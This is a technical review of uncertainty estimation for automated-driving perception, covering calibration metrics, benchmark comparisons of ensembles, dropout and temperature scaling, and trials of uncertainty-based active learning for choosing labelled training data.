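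In reply, Sicking and colleagues note that ensembles and dropout with a predicted variance separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty without extra computation. Even an imperfect split can help choose images for labelling. If most of the chosen images are useful, including a few obscured pedestrians wastes some money but does no harm. A braking system mainly needs the total uncertainty and can do without the split. A requirement that sets separate limits for the two kinds is harder to justify, especially since the boundary between them moves whenever engineers change the model or add a sensor, as in Gansch and Adee's planet example.

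### Choosing a method from the requirements

Many methods exist, but each solves only part of the problem, so the choice has to start from what the vehicle needs. Sicking and colleagues at Volkswagen, Fraunhofer IAIS and the University of Bonn propose a five-step procedure: collecting the requirements, turning them into measurable criteria, choosing a method, planning the tests, and running them. If a test fails, developers choose a different method or change the test plan.

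Engineers first establish what the estimate is for and how much access they have to the network. A passive monitor that only collects data for later improvement can be useful even if its estimates are accurate only on average. An active monitor that triggers braking needs accurate estimates in individual critical situations, and slightly overestimating uncertainty gives it a safety margin. If a supplier delivers the detector as a sealed component, engineers can only process its inputs and outputs, so they cannot use dropout or add a variance output. The estimate also needs a wider operational design domain than the detector. If the detector is meant for light rain, its uncertainty estimate must still work in heavy rain to show that the detector's limit has been passed.

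In the second step, engineers sort the requirements into ten categories. Three concern the quality of the estimate: calibration over the whole dataset, calibration in particular situations, and usefulness for a task like rejecting false detections. Two others concern how well theory and experiments support the method and whether it separates the kinds of uncertainty. Four technical categories cover large networks, computing and storage, lost accuracy, and simplicity, and the last covers requirements specific to the application. Engineers then express each measurable requirement as a triple of a data specification, a quality measure and a threshold. For example, a car may overtake a cyclist only if there is high certainty that it can keep a distance of one metre throughout. The data specification for this requirement is images with at least one cyclist at short range, mostly in towns.

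The third step compares each method with these criteria. For an emergency braking system with little spare computing power and full access to the network, a predicted variance meets the limits on time and storage but omits epistemic uncertainty. An ensemble covers both kinds of uncertainty but exceeds the limits. Monte Carlo dropout saves storage but not time, so engineers might restrict it to the last layers. Sicking and colleagues expect many applications to need such combinations. One entry in their 2022 comparison is now out of date, because GroupEnsemble can make five predictions in less than five times the time needed for one.

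One proposal divides testing into four levels. The first consists of technical tests, which check running time, invalid values and similar properties. The second consists of global tests, which measure average quality inside and outside the detector's domain. The third covers critical subsets and single situations, and the fourth is left open for new methods. The third level is necessary because errors can cancel out in an average. For example, the overall figure can still be good when the estimated uncertainty is too low for pedestrians near the car and too high for parked cars.

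The threshold in each triple is the hardest part to justify. Society sets a tolerable collision rate for the whole vehicle, and a team has to translate that rate through the planner, predictor and tracker into a limit on the detector's uncertainty. Sicking and colleagues concede that this translation is inevitably qualitative and needs additional assumptions, so two competent teams could follow the procedure with the same requirements and choose different methods.

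## Benchmark tests of whether the estimates match the errors

Engineers can test a requirement on uncertainty once they have recordings in which people have labeled the objects. They run the detector on these recordings, match its boxes to the labels, mark each box as right or wrong, and compare the results with the detector's confidence scores. Scores can be well calibrated without separating right boxes from wrong ones, and vice versa, so most benchmarks report several measures.

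### Calibration error

The most common measure, the expected calibration error (ECE), compares confidence with accuracy in groups. Engineers sort the outputs into bins by confidence, find the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct outputs in each bin, and average the gaps in proportion to the number of outputs:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |conf_b − acc_b|

Suppose a detector outputs 200 boxes. It gives 100 of them a confidence of 0.9, and 80 of these are correct. It gives the other 100 a confidence of 0.6, and 60 are correct. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.1 and 0, and each bin holds half the boxes, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05.

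Now suppose the detector gives all 200 boxes a confidence of 0.7. Since 140 of them, or 70%, are right, confidence matches accuracy and the ECE is 0. These perfectly calibrated scores can't help find errors, because the 60 wrong boxes have the same score as the 140 right ones. The first set of scores had a worse ECE but put 40 of the 60 errors in the less confident group.

Beemelmanns and colleagues use a version of calibration error for object detectors, the detection calibration error (D-ECE). It replaces accuracy with precision, the share of boxes in a bin that match a labelled object. Their matching rule, from nuScenes, accepts a box whose centre is within 2 m of the labelled centre. A box 1.9 m to one side of a pedestrian therefore counts as fully correct, even though an error of that size can place the pedestrian on the pavement instead of in the lane. A stricter version gives a credit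 of 1 − d/2 to a box whose centre is d metres off, so a box half a metre off scores 0.75. Before correction, their camera detector has a lower D-ECE than their lidar detector (8.6% against 15.5%) but a higher error on the stricter version (27.2% against 17.4%).

The ECE can also hide large errors in small bins, because it weights each bin by its size. In semantic segmentation, a network assigns a class to every pixel, and most pixels in a street image are easy, such as road and sky. Suppose 9,900 pixels have a confidence of 0.99 and 99% of them are right, while 100 pixels at the edge of a pedestrian have a confidence of 0.6 and only 20% are right. The ECE is only 0.004. In *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation*, Kirscher, Kahl and colleagues (2026) therefore also report the average calibration error, which gives every non-empty bin the same weight and would be 0.2 here.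 On brain scans, which are mostly background, one of their corrections reduced an ensemble's ECE from 0.340 to 0.000 (rounded), while the average calibration error rose from 0.087 to 0.166.

The test for box coordinates uses intervals because their error is measured in metres rather than as right or wrong. If the predicted variances are correct, the 50% interval contains the labelled position in half of the cases and the 90% interval in nine out of ten. The miscalibration area averages the difference between the stated and observed shares over all levels from 0 to 100%. Its worst value is 50%, which occurs when the intervals never contain the labelled position or always do.

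### AUROC and rejection curves

The detector with a constant score of 0.7 fails a ranking test based on AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong output has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting half. The first detector in the example has 60 wrong and 140 correct boxes, which make 8,400 pairs. In 3,200 pairs the wrong box has a score of 0.6 and the correct one 0.9, and in 4,000 pairs the scores are equal. The AUROC is therefore (3,200 + 2,000) / 8,400 = 0.62. With a constant score, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5.

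AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Lowering every 0.9 to 0.8 would correct the calibration but leave the AUROC at 0.62. For the same reason, AUROC may not reveal that a rejection threshold no longer works in new conditions. AUROC can also fall when the detector improves. If retraining fixes 30 of the 40 errors in the 0.6 group and changes nothing else, the error rate falls from 30% to 15%, but the AUROC drops to 0.40 because most of the remaining errors have a score of 0.9. Comparing the AUROC of two detectors without also comparing their error rates is therefore misleading.

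A rejection curve is closer to how a vehicle would use the estimate. Engineers discard the most uncertain outputs step by step and plot the error rate of the rest. In the example, rejecting the 0.6 group reduces the error rate from 30% to 20% but also discards 60 correct boxes. If all boxes have the same score, the rejection is random and the error rate stays at about 30%. With a perfect ranking, the error rate would reach zero after rejecting 30% of the boxes.

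*Torch-Uncertainty* (2025), which presents a software library for comparing uncertainty methods, reports one point on this curve for MUAD, a set of synthetic street scenes. Among the 80% of pixels with the highest confidence, the error rate was 1.20% for a plain segmentation network and 1.72% for the same type of network with Monte Carlo dropout. Like AUROC, the curve depends on the network's accuracy as well as its uncertainty estimates, since a more accurate network has a lower curve even if it rejects pixels at random. The curve also ignores what happens after an output is rejected, although a vehicle that discards an uncertain pedestrian box still has to decide whether to brake.

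### Proper scoring rules

A proper scoring rule is a penalty whose expected value is lowest when the model outputs the true probability. The Brier score is the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct box and 0 for a wrong one. At a confidence of 0.9, the penalty is 0.01 if the box is correct and 0.81 if it is wrong. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, so the penalties for the same box are 0.11 and 2.30. Because the NLL has no upper limit, a few confident mistakes can dominate it.

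| Confidence of the two groups | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.205 | 0.609 |
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.210 | 0.611 |
| 0.8 and 0.6 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.200 | 0.587 |

Both rules rank the constant detector last, although its ECE is perfect. The margins are small because most of the penalty comes from the 30% error rate. The Brier score of 0.205 consists of 0.210, which is the same for any detector with this error rate, plus 0.005 for poor calibration, minus 0.010 for separating a group with fewer errors from one with more. An engineer who sees only the total cannot tell which part has changed.

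For box coordinates, the NLL is the loss that trains a predicted variance, up to a constant. The energy score is an alternative:

ES = E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖

Here X and X′ are independent draws from the predicted distribution, and y is the labelled position. Without the second term, a model could always lower its penalty by understating the spread. For a box centre that is 0.5 m off along one axis, the energy score is 0.44 m if σ is 0.1 m, 0.30 m if σ is 0.5 m, and 0.62 m if σ is 2.5 m. The energy score therefore penalises overstating the error fivefold more than understating it fivefold, whereas the NLL does the opposite.

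Harakeh and Waslander recommended the energy score for detectors in *Estimating and Evaluating Regression Predictive Uncertainty in Deep Object Detectors* (2021). They had found that training with the negative log-likelihood (NLL) can produce wide distributions whether or not the predicted box is accurate. The energy score makes sense for a detector that predicts wide distributions for every box. But for braking, understating an error is usually more dangerous than overstating it, so both scores are worth reporting.

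### Temperature scaling and the data behind it

To fit the number T by which temperature scaling divides every logit, engineers minimise the NLL on held-out labelled data:

T* = argmin over T of −Σ_i log softmax(z_i / T)_{y_i}

Dividing the logits by a positive T does not change which class scores highest, so the detector's decisions stay the same. However, T is the only adjustable parameter, so it cannot correct each confidence level separately. With two classes, T = 1.59 lowers the 0.9 in the example to the correct value of 0.8, but it also lowers the 0.6, which was already correct, to 0.56. The ECE therefore falls from 0.05 to 0.018 rather than to 0.

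More seriously, T is fitted to particular recordings and may be wrong for other conditions. Suppose boxes with a raw score of 0.94 are right 86% of the time on dry streets, which corresponds to a T of 1.5. If boxes with the same raw score are right only 70% of the time in rain, T would have to be 3.25. A vehicle that still uses 1.5 in rain reports 0.86, so its planner uses an error rate of 14% when the actual rate is 30%. Engineers can fit another T for rain, but they need labelled recordings of rain, and the vehicle needs a way to select the right T.

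Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) knew of no rigorous large-scale comparison of uncertainty methods under dataset shift, so in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* they ran one on classification problems and measured how accuracy and calibration changed. Arnez and colleagues cite the paper for the finding that deep ensembles are more robust to shift, and give this as one reason for recommending ensembles in vehicles. Whether the advantage carries over to driving depends a good deal on the task. In classification, each input has one label, so the outputs of an ensemble of five networks need no matching.

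### 3D detection: ensembles lose to a simple correction

Beemelmanns and colleagues tested a camera detector and a lidar detector on nuScenes. They used 40% of the validation recordings to fit the corrections and 60% to test them. The ensembles had six networks, and dropout used six runs. To create the shift, they applied ten kinds of camera and lidar corruption to the validation data at three levels of severity. The table gives the D-ECE in per cent, averaged over object classes and over confidence thresholds from 0.05 to 0.60.

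| Method | Camera, normal | Camera, corrupted | Lidar, normal | Lidar, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 8.6 | 13.0 | 15.5 | 22.5 |
| Ensemble | 9.1 | – | 16.0 | – |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 9.5 | – | 16.5 | – |
| One temperature for all classes | 7.9 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 15.8 |
| Isotonic regression for each class | 3.0 | 7.4 | 1.9 | 7.1 |
| The same with a density score | 3.0 | 7.2 | 1.8 | 6.9 |

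Isotonic regression replaces each score with the precision observed for similar scores, using a step function that never decreases. On normal data it cuts the camera detector's calibration error by about two thirds, while ensembles and dropout do slightly worse than no correction at all. The ensemble also reduces the camera detector's mean average precision, the usual measure of detection accuracy, from 38.3 to 33.2, partly because the clustering step merged neighbouring objects. The result therefore reflects the merging of boxes as much as the disagreement between networks. The main results for corrupted data leave out ensembles and dropout, so they cannot confirm or refute the advantage Arnez and colleagues reported.

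On the camera detector, corruption more than doubles the calibration error that remains after isotonic regression. Isotonic regression for each class still removes over 40% of the uncalibrated model's error under corruption, while scaling with a single temperature only lowers it from 13.0 to 12.3. Beemelmanns and colleagues write that the standard corrections come close to the uncalibrated model under corruption, which is true of the single temperature but not of isotonic regression.

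Their own method, which adjusts the correction by how familiar an object's features are, improves calibration by only about 0.2 percentage points more on corrupted data. It helped more when they trained and calibrated the camera detector in Boston and tested it in Singapore, where the D-ECE was 10.1% without correction, 5.1% with isotonic regression and 3.6% with the density score added. The method may work better for a change of city than for sensor noise, but two kinds of shift are too few to be sure.

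The results for box position differ even more. The miscalibration area for the camera detector's box centres was 35.9% for dropout, 28.9% for the ensemble and 4.4% for a variance that the network learned to predict. The worst possible value is 50%, so the first two are close to useless as error bars. However, the comparison put dropout and the ensemble at a disadvantage. Beemelmanns and colleagues computed the variances for these two methods from the scatter of the clustered boxes, which covers epistemic uncertainty but omits sensor noise. They do not mention adding the variance that each network can predict.

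Training the variances with Harakeh and Waslander's energy score instead of the log-likelihood loss gave a larger miscalibration area on normal data for the camera detector's box centres (6.9% against 4.4%), but a smaller one for the lidar detector's (3.4% against 4.7%). On corrupted data, the energy score again did worse for the camera detector and better for the lidar detector, so neither loss is better in general. Fitting a temperature to each class after training reduced the miscalibration area on normal data to below 2% for both detectors.

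### Segmentation: ensembles do better

Segmentation networks all label the same pixels, so combining their outputs needs no clustering. Kirscher and colleagues trained five segmentation networks on Cityscapes, a set of street images taken in clear weather. They fitted the corrections on 50 images and tested them on 400. The ECE was 0.063 for a single network, 0.044 for the ensemble and 0.011 for the ensemble with temperature scaling. A measure that accounts for distance to object boundaries fell proportionally less, from 0.182 to 0.136 and then 0.069. Locating a pedestrian depends on finding her edges, so the overall ECE makes the result look better than it is.

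More flexible corrections can make the results worse. Dirichlet calibration fits 420 parameters on this dataset instead of one, and it can change which class scores highest. Applied to the same ensemble, it gave an ECE of 0.033 and reduced the Dice score, a measure of overlap with the labels, from 78.1 to 64.8. Kirscher and colleagues attribute such declines to the small calibration set of 50 images and to a mismatch between the loss used to train the network and the loss used to fit the correction. They therefore recommend comparing several corrections on data that was not used to fit any of them. They report that their main trends also hold on corrupted Cityscapes images.

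In *DA-Cal*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested a larger shift, from clear-weather Cityscapes images to ACDC images taken in fog, at night, in rain and in snow. Their networks had already adapted to the new conditions by training on unlabelled images from them. For one network, MIC, the ECE on ACDC was 0.189 without correction and 0.157 with a temperature fitted on Cityscapes. An ensemble reached 0.146. The clear-weather temperature removed only 17% of the error, whereas temperature scaling removed 75% of the ensemble's error in the Cityscapes test by Kirscher and colleagues. The percentages are not strictly comparable, since the networks differ and Li and colleagues balance the classes when they compute the ECE, but the difference is in the direction we would expect from the rain example.

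Li and colleagues also tested two shifts from computer-generated street images to Cityscapes. Across all three shifts and four adaptation methods, the ensemble had a lower ECE than temperature scaling fitted to the original data in all 12 comparisons. They tested dropout on only one shift, with three of the adaptation methods. Its ECE was higher than the ensemble's in all three cases and slightly higher than that of temperature scaling in two. Their own method, which trains a small extra network to predict a temperature for every pixel, had the lowest ECE throughout, reaching 0.106 on ACDC with MIC. Training it requires unlabelled images of the new conditions, so it suits a developer who expects snow and has already driven in it, but it helps less with conditions nobody foresaw.

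The ranking of ensembles and dropout is less clear on other data. In *Torch-Uncertainty*'s tests on MUAD, ensembles of four networks did best on most measures but had a slightly higher calibration error than dropout with ten runs, 1.58% against 1.52%. *Extracting Uncertainty Estimates from Mixtures of Experts for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) found that raising the dropout rate, the share of units switched off, improved calibration but made the segmentation less accurate. A benchmark that tries only one dropout rate therefore doesn't show how dropout performs at other rates. The paper also found that using up to 20 runs gave no better calibration than using two.

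### Trajectory forecasting: more candidates, better scores

A trajectory predictor outputs several candidate paths for each road user, usually with a probability for each. The usual accuracy measure scores only the candidate closest to the path the road user actually took. *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction via Rule-Regularized Heteroscedastic Deep Classification* (2025) adds the NLL, the ECE and the rank of the true path when the candidates are sorted by probability. It describes the rank as a measure of calibration too, but the rank, like AUROC, depends only on order, so a predictor can overstate the probability of its top candidate every time without affecting the rank.

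Measuring error on only the closest candidate path favours methods that produce many candidates. *Evidential Uncertainty Estimation for Multi-Modal Trajectory Prediction* (2025) compares an evidential predictor with dropout, ensembles and a small network that learns to predict the error. Dropout and ensembles generate 30 candidates by running the predictor repeatedly, and one of the 30 is likely to be close to the true path. The number of candidates can therefore also improve their score on a test of uncertainty, the area under the retention curve. This curve plots the error of the predictions that remain after the uncertain ones are rejected.

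*Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) builds a dropout version and an ensemble version of a highway predictor. It reports that the ensemble contains at least one path with a more accurate final position. This helps a planner only if the probabilities indicate which path that is.

Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *ControlledShifts*, compared four predictors under distribution shift, not several uncertainty methods, but their results give some information about the probabilities. They split about 45,000 scenarios from Waymo's motion dataset in several ways. For one split, they held back the 15% of scenarios with the most background agents, meaning road users who have no effect on what the automated vehicle does, and deleted these agents before testing. Ideally, this would not change the predictions for the vehicle. The Brier-FDE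 scores of the five models (the four predictors and a naive baseline) worsened from validation to test data by an average of 19.6% in this split, compared with 0.4% in a random split.

By its usual definition, the Brier-FDE adds (1 − p)² to the final distance error of the best candidate, where p is that candidate's probability. Navarro and colleagues also list the distance error, and subtracting it leaves the probability part. Under shift, this part rose from 0.475 to 0.542 for the predictor Wayformer and from 0.516 to 0.625 for the predictor MTR, so both gave less probability to the best candidate. For AutoBot it stayed at 0.694, the value for a model that always gives each of six candidates a probability of one sixth. This suggests that AutoBot's probabilities were uninformative even before the shift. AutoBot resembles the detector that scores every box 0.7, and on this part of the score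 alone it would look immune to shift. Navarro and colleagues trained every model only once per split, so small differences between models could also come from random starting weights.

### Missed objects, wrong labels and rare cases

Every measure for detectors is calculated from the boxes that the detector outputs, so objects it misses are not counted. If the detector in the first example had missed another 50 pedestrians, its ECE would still be 0.05 and its AUROC 0.62. The D-ECE covers only detections, and the miscalibration area only correct ones. A detector that suppresses its most difficult candidates could therefore look better calibrated while finding fewer people.

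Counting misses separately, by distance and occlusion, shows how often they happen but doesn't warn the vehicle when one occurs. Segmentation has an advantage here because it assigns a probability to every pixel, including those of a missed pedestrian. This helps only if the network classifies those pixels with low confidence, and it may classify them as road with high confidence. Benchmarks with unknown objects test a related failure.

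The labels are also imperfect. Suppose that 95 of 100 boxes with a confidence of 0.95 contain a real pedestrian, but the labellers overlooked 5 of these people. The benchmark counts only 90 boxes as correct and reports a gap of 0.05 for scores that are perfectly calibrated. Random omissions like these at least make the detector look worse than it is, whereas consistent ones can make it look better. If the labellers left out people on kick scooters in both the training and the test recordings, the benchmark does not penalise a detector for missing them.

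Finally, an average gives every output the same weight, however serious the error. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, contrast this with safety engineering, which typically treats risk as exposure multiplied by severity, so that rare events with severe consequences can matter as much as frequent events with mild ones. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* adds that high uncertainty about a distant object may have no effect on the planned path, while a confident error near the vehicle can be dangerous. Averaging over classes, as Beemelmanns and colleagues do, gives rare classes more weight, but rare situations within a class still count for little. Among 10,000 pedestrian detections, 50 detections of children stepping out from between parked cars at night could have a calibration gap of 0.5 and add only 0.0025 to the ECE.

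Those 50 cases can be tested separately, but they are too few to reveal a low error rate reliably. A detector that is wrong in 3% of such cases would get all 50 right about one time in five.

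## Trials of choosing training data by uncertainty

Rare situations stay rare in a dataset largely because people have to label it by hand. Active learning uses the model to help choose which frames are worth paying to label. *Scalable Active Learning for Object Detection* (Haussmann, Fenzi and colleagues, 2020) describes a production system that NVIDIA built for this purpose. Engineers train a detector on a labelled set and run it on unlabelled recordings. The software scores each frame by the detector's uncertainty and selects a batch. People label the batch, the engineers add it to the training set and retrain the detector, and the cycle repeats until the labelling budget runs out. In one trial, the engineers picked 19,000 images from a pool of 2 million, just under 1%.

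### One score for a whole frame

Labelling teams usually receive whole frames, but a detector is uncertain about particular places in a frame. The NVIDIA detector outputs a probability for every class at every position in the image, so the software can compute an entropy at each one. Entropy is high both for a woman half hidden by a van and for an unfamiliar vehicle, whereas an ensemble's mutual information should be low for the woman if all the networks are equally unsure about her. Haussmann and colleagues also tried a gradient score, which treats the detector's own prediction as the correct label and measures how much a training step on that label would change the last layer.

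The software then has to reduce thousands of values to one score per frame. Suppose one frame contains a half-hidden pedestrian with a score of 0.9 and three cars with 0.1 each, while another contains 20 parked cars with 0.3 each. Taking the maximum ranks the pedestrian's frame first, at 0.9 against 0.3, but a single odd reflection can then decide the score of a whole frame. Taking the sum ranks the parked cars first, at 6.0 against 1.2, and labelling that frame takes 20 boxes instead of four. Averaging over all positions in the image gives the same ranking as the sum, because every image has the same number of positions. *Inconsistency-based Active Learning for LiDAR Object Detection* (2025) mentions another approach, by Wu, which scores each box separately and discards the most redundant samples.

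### Near-copies from one recording

Picking the frames with the highest uncertainty scores works badly on video. If a test car waits at a crossing in the rain for 20 seconds and records ten frames a second, it produces 200 almost identical images. If one has a high score, so do the rest, and the labellers may have to draw a box around the same pedestrian 200 times.

The usual remedy is to reward frames for differing from those already selected. Software computes a feature vector for each frame and measures the distances between vectors. In the version of the core-set method that Haussmann and colleagues used, the next frame is the one with the largest value of

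s(x) · min d(x, c)

where s(x) is the uncertainty score of frame x and the minimum runs over all frames c selected so far. A near-copy with a score of 0.9 at a distance of 0.1 gets 0.09. A frame from another street with a score of 0.6 at a distance of 1 gets 0.6 and goes to the labellers instead.

Haussmann and colleagues compared such rules on batches of 10,000 images. They measured detection accuracy as a mean average precision, weighted over object sizes, on a scale from 0 to 100. Random choice gave 69.70, choosing the images with the highest uncertainty scores gave 70.38, and the best combination of uncertainty and diversity gave 71.33. The choice of features and distance mattered, and one combination reached only 70.17, less than uncertainty alone.

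*TSceneJAL* (Lei, Peng and colleagues, 2024) uses three rules to choose 600 lidar scenes for labelling. It first picks the 1,800 scenes with the most even mix of object classes, then the 1,500 of those that differ most from one another in the type and position of their objects, and finally the 600 with the most uncertain boxes. The second rule added 0.8 points of accuracy on KITTI and 1.6 on Lyft, another set of driving recordings. Lei and colleagues attribute the larger gain to Lyft's continuous sequences, which contain more repetition.

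### NVIDIA's trials

For their main comparison, Haussmann and colleagues used 847,000 labelled images and hid most of the labels. They trained six networks on 100,000 random images, used each rule to select another 200,000, and trained a new detector on each enlarged set.

| Selection rule | Accuracy | Labelled boxes (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 73.36 | 3.70 |
| Mutual information from dropout, one network | 71.98 | 3.10 |
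| Entropy, maximum | 75.21 | 5.30 |
| Entropy, average | 73.53 | 6.82 |
| Mutual information from the ensemble, maximum | 75.30 | 4.77 |
| Entropy of the final boxes, sum | 75.71 | 7.11 |

All the rules chose the same number of images, but the most accurate one needed almost twice as many boxes as random choice. Haussmann and colleagues preferred the ensemble's mutual information, which gained 1.9 points with 29% more boxes. The extra boxes probably don't account for the whole gain, because in a separate run, increasing a random training set from 300,000 to 500,000 images added only 0.8 points.

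That run lasted for three rounds. At 300,000 images, active selection led random choice by 3.2 points (70.9 against 67.7), but at 700,000 the lead was 0.3 points. The lead shrank partly because any two selections of 700,000 images from 847,000 share at least 553,000. Accuracy continued to rise when the software could also pick images that already had labels, so that the detector trained on difficult ones more than once. It reached 73.2 with 402,000 distinct images, compared with 69.0 for training once on everything. Much of that gain must come from repeating difficult images, which a developer can do without buying new labels. Compared with random choice, accuracy rose most for bicycles (65.3 against 56.5) and fell slightly for cars (91.9 against 92.3).

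The trial with 2 million images was closer to a developer's everyday problem. The existing detector was weak on pedestrians and cyclists at night. Eight networks scored night-time images that engineers had shortlisted using recording data, and the software selected the 19,000 with the highest uncertainty. Experts picked another 19,000 by hand. On test images from both selections, training on the software's selection improved accuracy by 5.9 points for bicycles and 3.3 for people, compared with 1.4 and 0.7 for the experts' selection. (The paper's text gives 1.1 for the last figure, but its table gives 0.74.) Labelling took about the same time for both. The experts tended to pick long stretches of the same video, so near-copies are a problem for manual selection too. The trial did not compare either selection with a random one.

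### Later trials against random choice

Choosing data by uncertainty has performed less well in later trials. Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, chose ten-second clips to train a planner that turns sensor data directly into a path. They scored the planner from 0 to 100 on how well it followed driving rules, such as staying on the road and avoiding collisions. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learnability-Driven Submodular Optimization for Active Roadside 3D Detection*, used cameras mounted beside the road rather than in a car. The figures in the table are comparable only within a row.

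| Trial and labelling budget | Random | Uncertainty | Diversity | The study's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues, KITTI, 32% of frames | 58.75 | 58.79 | 58.92 | 61.32 |
| Lei and colleagues, nuScenes, 13% of frames | 11.24 | 11.17 | 11.56 | 12.28 |
| Mao and colleagues, roadside images, 32,000 objects | 34.74 | 36.53 | 30.17 | 38.50 |
| Dimlioglu and colleagues, OpenScene, 4,000 clips | 80.38 | 73.46 | 83.63 | 84.25 |
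| Dimlioglu and colleagues, Navtrain, 1,600 clips | 88.62 | 87.75 | 89.30 | 90.18 |

Uncertainty alone clearly beat random choice in only one of the five rows, and that result depended on the uncertainty score used. Entropy reached 36.53, while another score reached 28.93 with the same detector. Diversity alone did better than random choice in four rows and worse in the roadside trial. Each study's own method came first, as is common in papers that propose a method, but three groups found that combining several criteria, or measuring the benefit of the data directly, works better than uncertainty alone.

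The effects also differed widely between classes, which the averages do not show. On KITTI, selection by dropout uncertainty barely changed the average because it raised accuracy on pedestrians from 38.9 to 45.1 but lowered it by about three points each on cars and cyclists. A developer who is worried about pedestrians might accept that. On Rope3D, a second roadside dataset, selection by entropy raised the average by 0.4 points because accuracy on vehicles improved, but accuracy fell from 1.5 to 1.0 on pedestrians and from 14.8 to 13.0 on cyclists.

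Which selection method performs best can depend on whether the labelling budget counts scenes, frames or objects. *The Why, When, and How to Use Active Learning* (2024) reports that entropy beat random choice on nuScenes with a budget counted in whole scenes. Lei and colleagues counted frames on the same dataset and found no gain from uncertainty. The two studies also used different detectors, but a rule that favours crowded scenes yields more labelled objects from the same number of scenes. Mao and colleagues used a fairer budget of 32,000 objects. They also describe it as 20% of the boxes, but it is only about 13% of the boxes in their training split. *IDEAL-M3D* (2025) proposes plotting accuracy against the number of labelled objects for every method and comparing the areas under the curves up to a common budget.

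Claims that part of a dataset can match the whole also need a random baseline. *HeAL3D* (Rivera, Prabhakaran and Lienkamp, 2025) matched the accuracy of training on all of KITTI with 24% of the samples, using a score that accounts for an object's distance and its number of lidar points. This shows that KITTI contains a lot of repetition, but a random 24% might have come close. The baseline also needs more than one random draw. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026), a paper on wildlife data, cites studies whose reported results for random sampling differ by up to 13% with the same dataset and settings. Given that variation, the gap of 0.07 points between dropout and random choice on nuScenes is too small to be meaningful.

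### Why uncertain frames can teach little

Some images are uncertain because nobody could tell what is in them. To test how such images affect training, Mao and colleagues trained detectors separately on images that are easy to interpret from a single camera view and on ambiguous ones, with the same labelling budget and class balance. Detectors trained on the ambiguous images were less accurate on cars and pedestrians than those trained on the easy images, and about as accurate on cyclists. Training used the dataset's original labels, which annotators usually check against a second view or sensor, so bad labels did not cause the loss. In a deployment without that second view, the labels would be worse and the loss would probably be larger. Mao and colleagues therefore first favour images in which the network is confident about distance, and only then look for rare classes and unusual layouts.

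In theory, selecting by epistemic uncertainty should avoid this problem. On KITTI, Lei and colleagues got 59.83 with aleatoric uncertainty alone, 59.66 with epistemic alone and 59.69 with both. The differences are too small to favour either kind, but they are consistent with the doubts of Sicking and colleagues about whether the two can be separated in practice.

A weak early model makes the scores unreliable. Lei and colleagues describe a case where the first detector, trained on a few hundred scenes, detected several objects of different classes in a scene that contained one car. The scene should have scored 0 for its mix of classes but scored 0.95, so the software was likely to pick it. Ignoring detections with low confidence raised the final accuracy achieved with this rule from 59.16 to 60.03. NVIDIA's first networks were trained on 100,000 labelled images, which may be one reason why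 uncertainty worked better there. Its pool and detectors were also different, so the comparison can't confirm this.

The most striking failure was in planning. Before any selection, the OpenScene planner scored 72.0. Adding 250 random clips raised this to 72.8, while adding the 250 most uncertain clips lowered it to 70.8. Selection by uncertainty took about 3,600 clips to match the score that random selection reached with 250. Dimlioglu and colleagues measured uncertainty as the entropy over 16,384 candidate paths, and selection may have failed because this entropy is a poor measure of doubt. If the planner splits its probability equally among 16 paths that differ by a few centimetres, the entropy is 4 bits although nothing important is undecided. On Navtrain, which consists of non-trivial driving scenes chosen in advance, selection by uncertainty trailed random selection by only 0.9 points,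 possibly because the pool had few useless clips to pick.

Their own method doesn't use uncertainty at all. It groups the clips, for example by city, and estimates from small pilot runs how much the planner's score improves with n clips from each group:

ΔU(n) = a · (1 − exp(−n/τ))

Here a is the most that the group can contribute and τ describes how soon its benefit levels off. The software always takes the next clip from the group with the largest expected gain. It began with Boston and Singapore and moved on to Pittsburgh once the benefit of the first two had levelled off. It needed about 720 clips to match 4,000 random ones, but the pilot runs require extra training. The method also ranks the clips in each group by the planner's score on them, and computing that score requires knowing where the road and the other vehicles are. The method is therefore better suited to choosing among annotated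 recordings than to deciding what to annotate.

### Error rates on selected data

Frames chosen for their uncertainty are harder than average, so a detector makes more errors on them than it would on the road. Teams often split their newly labelled data into training and test sets. If they do so with these frames, the test set will overstate the detector's error rate on the road.

In NVIDIA's night-time trial, the model had selected half of the test images in the comparison above. When Haussmann and colleagues tested only on images that the experts had picked, the advantage for bicycles shrank from 5.9 against 1.4 points to 3.2 against 2.3. For people it almost disappeared (1.35 against 1.28). The experts' images are not a random sample of night driving either, so neither comparison gives the error rate to expect in a fleet. On the older, general test set, all the new models performed about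 as well as the original one, so the weakness at night had hardly affected scores on that set.

*Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* warns that active selection can also bias calibration and the choice of thresholds. A temperature fitted to difficult frames would probably be too high for ordinary ones, so the detector's confidence scores would be too low on most of its route. The simplest protection is to set aside a random test sample before selection begins and never add to it by uncertainty. Labelling this sample also costs money, which few studies include in their budgets.

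### Active testing

Most of the labels in a random test sample go to easy frames. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) proposes choosing test data by uncertainty as well. The software draws frames at random, with a higher probability for those where it predicts errors, and records the probability of each draw. To correct for the uneven sampling, frames that were more likely to be drawn count for less in the final average.

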